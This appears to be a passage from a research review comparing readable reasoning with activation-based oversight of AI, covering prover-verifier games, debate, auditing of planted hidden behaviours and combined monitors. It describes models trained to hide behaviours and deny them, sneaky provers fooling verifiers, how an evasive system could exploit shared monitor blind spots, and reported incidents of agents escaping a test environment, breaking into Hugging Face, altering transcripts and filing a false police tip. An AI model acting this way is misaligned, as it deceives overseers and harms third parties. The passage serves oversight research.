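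A model that deceives on purpose is worse still, and Kim and colleagues say that inspecting the model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while researchers change its activations, then checking whether its explanations match what happens. Testing people's predictions on new cases gives some protection, since a false lesson should lead to wrong predictions, but it gives less if the model can recognise the test and behave as the lesson says until the test ends.

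Finally, most work that needs oversight has no clear measure of success like winning a game. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, learners saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation before choosing whom to learn from. In the first generation after the machines, 90% chose a machine. In a simulation of the same process, machines brought no lasting benefit when learners copied someone at random. A person deciding whether to adopt a model's concept of a "safe" software change may wait months for evidence that the concept works, and a rare disaster might not show up in that time. She could test how well she predicts which changes the model classifies as safe, but a perfect score would only show that she had learned the model's concept, including any mistakes in it.

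## Which approach better supports oversight of systems more capable than their overseers?

A person who learns to predict what a model will label "safe" still has to decide whether to accept its work. If she could not have done the work herself, she needs explanations both to check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid, and to find out why the system acted as it did. The system's reasons matter because they can produce a correct answer now and still lead it to do harm later.

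An explanation can help overseers check a model's work or understand why it acted, and it can serve one purpose but fail at the other. A valid proof establishes a result even if the model found it by another route, but an account of why an agent deleted a file is useless if the agent had a different reason. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) covers both purposes when it says that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists harder questions about a model's reasons, such as whether it has an objective it would not disclose.

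### Training a model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked on the first purpose in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

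They count a solution method as checkable if it meets two conditions. Completeness means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it. Real networks can only approximate this, so the researchers trained towards it in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers.
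2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again, so that an old trick stops working.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also describes a model trained only to get the right answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Solutions from the helpful prover stayed about as easy for people to check as they had been before training. This is encouraging because writing for a weaker model also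 helped human readers, even though no person took part in the training.

OpenAI reports that the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone, which would put the starting accuracy at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

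The method also depended on the compute gap between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the two had equal compute, the verifier did not become harder to fool. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the method to work. If so, the method could fail when the prover is far more capable than its overseers, which is when they most need it.

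### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem by any method and another could turn the solution into a form that could be checked. Kim and Lee built a version of this by training a solver for correct answers, freezing it, and training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer.

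| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed nearly all of the tax, while the ordinary game achieved only 27% of the solver's improvement. This comparison may overstate the translator's advantage, because Kim and Lee say the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

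A translation counts as faithful here if it ends with the solver's answer, and 99.8% did. This is a much weaker standard than being true to the solver's computation, because the translator may invent a completely different derivation. A faithful translation also preserves wrong answers. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, so an overseer would depend on the verifier to reject those answers.

For work where any valid argument is enough, this seems the better design. Developers can leave the solver's own reasoning ungraded, which avoids rewarding it for looking good. But the translation reveals little about the solver's motives. Both games also need problems with known answers for training, while overseers most need help with problems whose answers nobody knows.

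### What debate and weak-to-strong training assume

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Kirchner and colleagues observe that this method, like many in scalable oversight, relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. They cite one experiment in which debates between people did not help judges who had little time, and another in which judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be honest or deceptive.

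Most of the cited debate experiments used questions about a story, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. The judges lacked information about the story but had all the concepts needed to understand it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about judges who lack the necessary concepts.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a software change is safe, and a human judges the debate. If one objects that the change lets two programs write to the same record at once, the judge can understand the objection and test it. But suppose the danger is a pattern in the software's behaviour that predicts failures well and that engineers have no concept for. The honest debater can only describe it approximately, while its opponent can offer a clear but false reassurance. Debate could still work if the pattern had a consequence the judge could observe, such as a crash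 in a simulation, but it would fail if the argument never reached a claim she could check using concepts she understands.

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Developers hope it will learn the concept behind the labels without copying the supervisor's mistakes. This assumes that the stronger model already represents something close to that concept.

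Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 software changes as safe or unsafe and gets 100 wrong. If her mistakes are random, the model cannot predict them, and its best strategy is to learn what "safe" means. If all 100 mislabelled changes contain a kind of flaw she cannot see, the rule "she would call it safe" fits all 1,000 labels, while the true concept fits only 900. Training then favours the rule that imitates her, which is the human simulator from the diamond example. Ontology mismatch makes this more likely, because the model may lack a single representation of "safe" but have a very good one of what people say about safety.

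### Auditors who read text against auditors who read activations

Auditors test the second purpose, finding out why a system acts as it does. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

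The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, which the target continued as plain text outside its role as an assistant. Two similar text-based tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and no tool that used activations did as well.

The activation tools did help on fourteen models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these, chat alone succeeded 40.2% of the time, the five activation tools averaged 46.9%, and the best text tool reached 86.6%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the activation tools made almost no difference on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, and steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

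These figures partly reflect how the researchers used the tools. Three of the activation tools read the target's response to 50 generic prompts, while the auditor could give the text tools hints about what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored or could not separate from noise, so a better auditor might get more out of the same activations.

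### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

An activation tool may also look useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained a third of their models to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and a third without any explanation. Each of the 720 small models answered yes or no from ten named pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

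Asking for explanations worked at least as well as any activation tool when the explanations were true, but the best activation tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were missing or false. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows a computation from feature to feature, gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues prove that such a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2). Here *I* is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has from the examples and the explanation. A gain of 5 percentage points therefore requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. If a true explanation already gives the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

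The tools that proved useful measure how strongly each piece of input affects the answer. They use the model's internals but report results in terms of named inputs such as "risk estimation", so the auditor never had to interpret a native representation. This may be the easiest way for an overseer to benefit from access to a model, at least when the relevant inputs have names.

Other studies are more favourable to activations. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes audits that steer a model's internal representation of a concept instead of rewording the input. These audits often found substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test found little, and a different way of varying the inputs supported this result. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also helped an auditor that had no access to the training data, though the auditor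 still failed most of the time.

Most of these comparisons use behaviours that researchers planted in the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that such results can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. *AuditBench* and *Pando* also tested what models say in conversation, not the long chains of thought of a reasoning model. In *Pando*, the overseer, GPT-5.1, was far more capable than the 2-billion-parameter model it audited. Of these experiments, only the prover-verifier games had a weaker checker oversee a stronger model.

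### Five tests for both approaches

| Test | Reasoning in human concepts | Study of native representations |
|---|---|---|
| Can a weaker checker use it? | Yes, if each step is within her ability | Only through tools or other models, which make mistakes of their own |
| Does it cover what drives behaviour? | Long plans fairly well, slight influences poorly | In principle everything, in practice what the tools can find and label |
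| Does it survive training pressure? | Often not, if developers reward how it looks | Better while developers keep the tools out of training |
| Does it survive growth in capability? | It weakens as models do more without writing | The activations remain, but there are more of them to interpret |
| Can an outside party contest it? | Yes, from transcripts, if they are genuine | Only with access to the model |

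Readable reasoning is the better basis for oversight today, mainly because of the first and last tests. A weaker checker can use it without trusting another tool, and so can a court or an outside investigator. Its weakness is that it may not last. Given the decline that Taylor and colleagues measured, a safety case that depends only on text could stop being valid with the next model.

Native representations are more durable than text, partly because any neural network will have activations, whatever happens to its writing. But people may not be able to interpret those activations, and training a model to satisfy an activation monitor would create the same incentive to evade it as training against a text monitor.

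Concept bottlenecks are easy to check and contest, but they suit only narrow decisions, such as approving loans or reading X-rays, where people can say in advance which factors should count.

### How much a second check adds

Since the two approaches have different weaknesses, an overseer might use both. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 20% of harmful acts and one that reads activations misses 30%. The share that gets past both is

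P(both miss) = P(text misses) × P(activations miss, given that text missed)

If the text monitor's 20% miss rate and the activation monitor's 30% miss rate are independent, both monitors miss the same case 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time. If the activation monitor misses everything the text monitor misses, both fail 20% of the time, and the activation monitor catches nothing the text monitor missed. The individual miss rates are the same in both situations, so the overseer cannot use them to determine which one she is in.

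Two monitors can miss many of the same acts even if neither influences the other, because some acts are harder to spot by any means. In this example, the monitors' misses are independent within each kind of act.

| Kind of harmful act | Share of all acts | Text monitor misses | Activation monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Hard to spot | 20% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
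| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

The overall rates are still 20% and 30%, but 15% of acts now get past both, two and a half times as many as in the simple calculation. Nearly all of these are the hard kind. A system that chose its acts to avoid detection would do even more damage, because it would concentrate on the hard kind.

Several features of current methods could make the text monitor and the activation monitor miss the same problems. Developers may train the activation monitor on examples that people labelled by reading transcripts, so it learns to find what the text already revealed. Both monitors may look for the same human concepts, such as "deception", and miss dangers that people have no concept for. The same language model may read the text and describe the activations, with the same blind spots in both tasks. A slight bias may also be hard to see in both the written reasoning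 and the activations, at least when the activations are read with the Jacobian lens.

*AuditBench* shows how much the choice between two checks can matter, even when both use text. The auditor that relied on chat missed a model's tendency to defer to users in 47 of 64 investigations, but missed a behaviour about animal welfare in only 4. When given summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it missed the first in 23 and the second in 27. If separate investigations of each behaviour are independent, a pair using only chat would miss these behaviours about 27% of the time on average, while a pair using one of each method would miss them about 15% of the time. A pair using only Petri would do about as well as the mixed pair, because Petri's misses are spread more evenly across the two behaviours.

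Developers can only learn the overlap by measuring it. They can plant harmful acts of many kinds and count how many both monitors miss. With 200 planted acts, a joint miss rate of 6% would mean about 12 misses and a rate of 15% about 30, which is a clear difference. With only 20 planted acts, the counts would be about 1 and 3, too close to distinguish the two rates. A good result applies only to the kinds of act that someone thought to plant.

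Combining monitors also adds false alarms. If the text monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and the activation monitor 2%, and those errors are independent, an overseer who investigates every flag will investigate nearly 3% of harmless actions, or almost 3,000 a day for an agent that takes 100,000 actions a day. She could investigate only actions that both monitors flag, but then she would catch fewer harmful acts than with either monitor alone.

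### Protecting readable reasoning or preparing to lose it

People who want a norm against giving up readable reasoning, including many critics of GPT-6 Astra's design, can point to an incident in July 2026. AI agents on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a report quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the breach. The system was not running at the time. The company's own estimate is hypothetical, but it suggests that text monitoring still had a lot to offer.

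The same incident shows why others do not want to rely on text. Henry reports that the agents looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts, and that METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful alterations. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. Henry concludes that nobody appears to have read that model's activations, and argues that the incident therefore does not show that its internals were unreadable.

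Anthropic's interpretability team is investing in reading activations. In the priorities update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team now favours research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the growth in silent reasoning and cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey calls for better activation monitoring and more work to evaluate and deploy it. This is a reason to expect progress, but it is not evidence that activation monitoring can already replace reading text.

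Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, describes a move away from fully reverse-engineering networks and towards solving specific problems, using experiments to measure progress. Henry quotes their judgement that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length, which are the models overseers care about most.

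Activation tools currently depend on readable text, which makes these two positions more compatible than they may seem. Anthropic's describer first learned to imitate guesses Claude made from written passages, and the better activation oracles learned from questions about chains of thought. If models stopped writing out their reasoning, researchers would lose many of the examples they use to train these tools and check their accuracy. A company that expects to read activations in the future therefore has a reason to keep its models' written reasoning readable.

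### Who can hold a system to account

The Hugging Face investigation also raises a legal question about accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinize. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

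In a case like that, a court might want to know whether the agent had evidence that the tip was false, and whether the developer could have foreseen what the agent would do. Reasoning in which the agent took the police department to be part of a simulation would suggest a different failure from reasoning in which it planned to mislead the police. If nobody can read the agent's written reasoning or its activations, the court has only the tip as evidence.

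A legislature could make developers pay for any harm their agents cause, regardless of the model's reasons. That would compensate victims and give companies a motive to be careful. But it would do less for someone who needs to show that a lender discriminated, since whether the decision was unlawful depends on the reason for it. Nor would it help the developer work out what to fix.

Readable text does not guarantee accountability either. Since the reasoning in the loan experiment left out religion, a rejected applicant could contest the decision only by resubmitting the application with a different religion. Outsiders can run such tests without reading the reasoning, if the company lets them submit enough queries.

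In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audited 32 models trained on data from a clinical trial, using only queries. In 96% of runs, it found flaws that researchers had planted. But checks on the models failed to confirm many of the other problems it reported. The audited models were also narrow predictors, whereas an agent's behaviour can depend on anything in a long conversation or a large body of code.

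An outside investigator studying an agent will usually need the records as well. She can recompute the model's activations by running it again on a stored transcript, but only if the developer has kept that version of the model and lets her use it. If an agent has altered the transcript, she will recompute the wrong activations, so the developer also has to keep the logs where its agents cannot change them.
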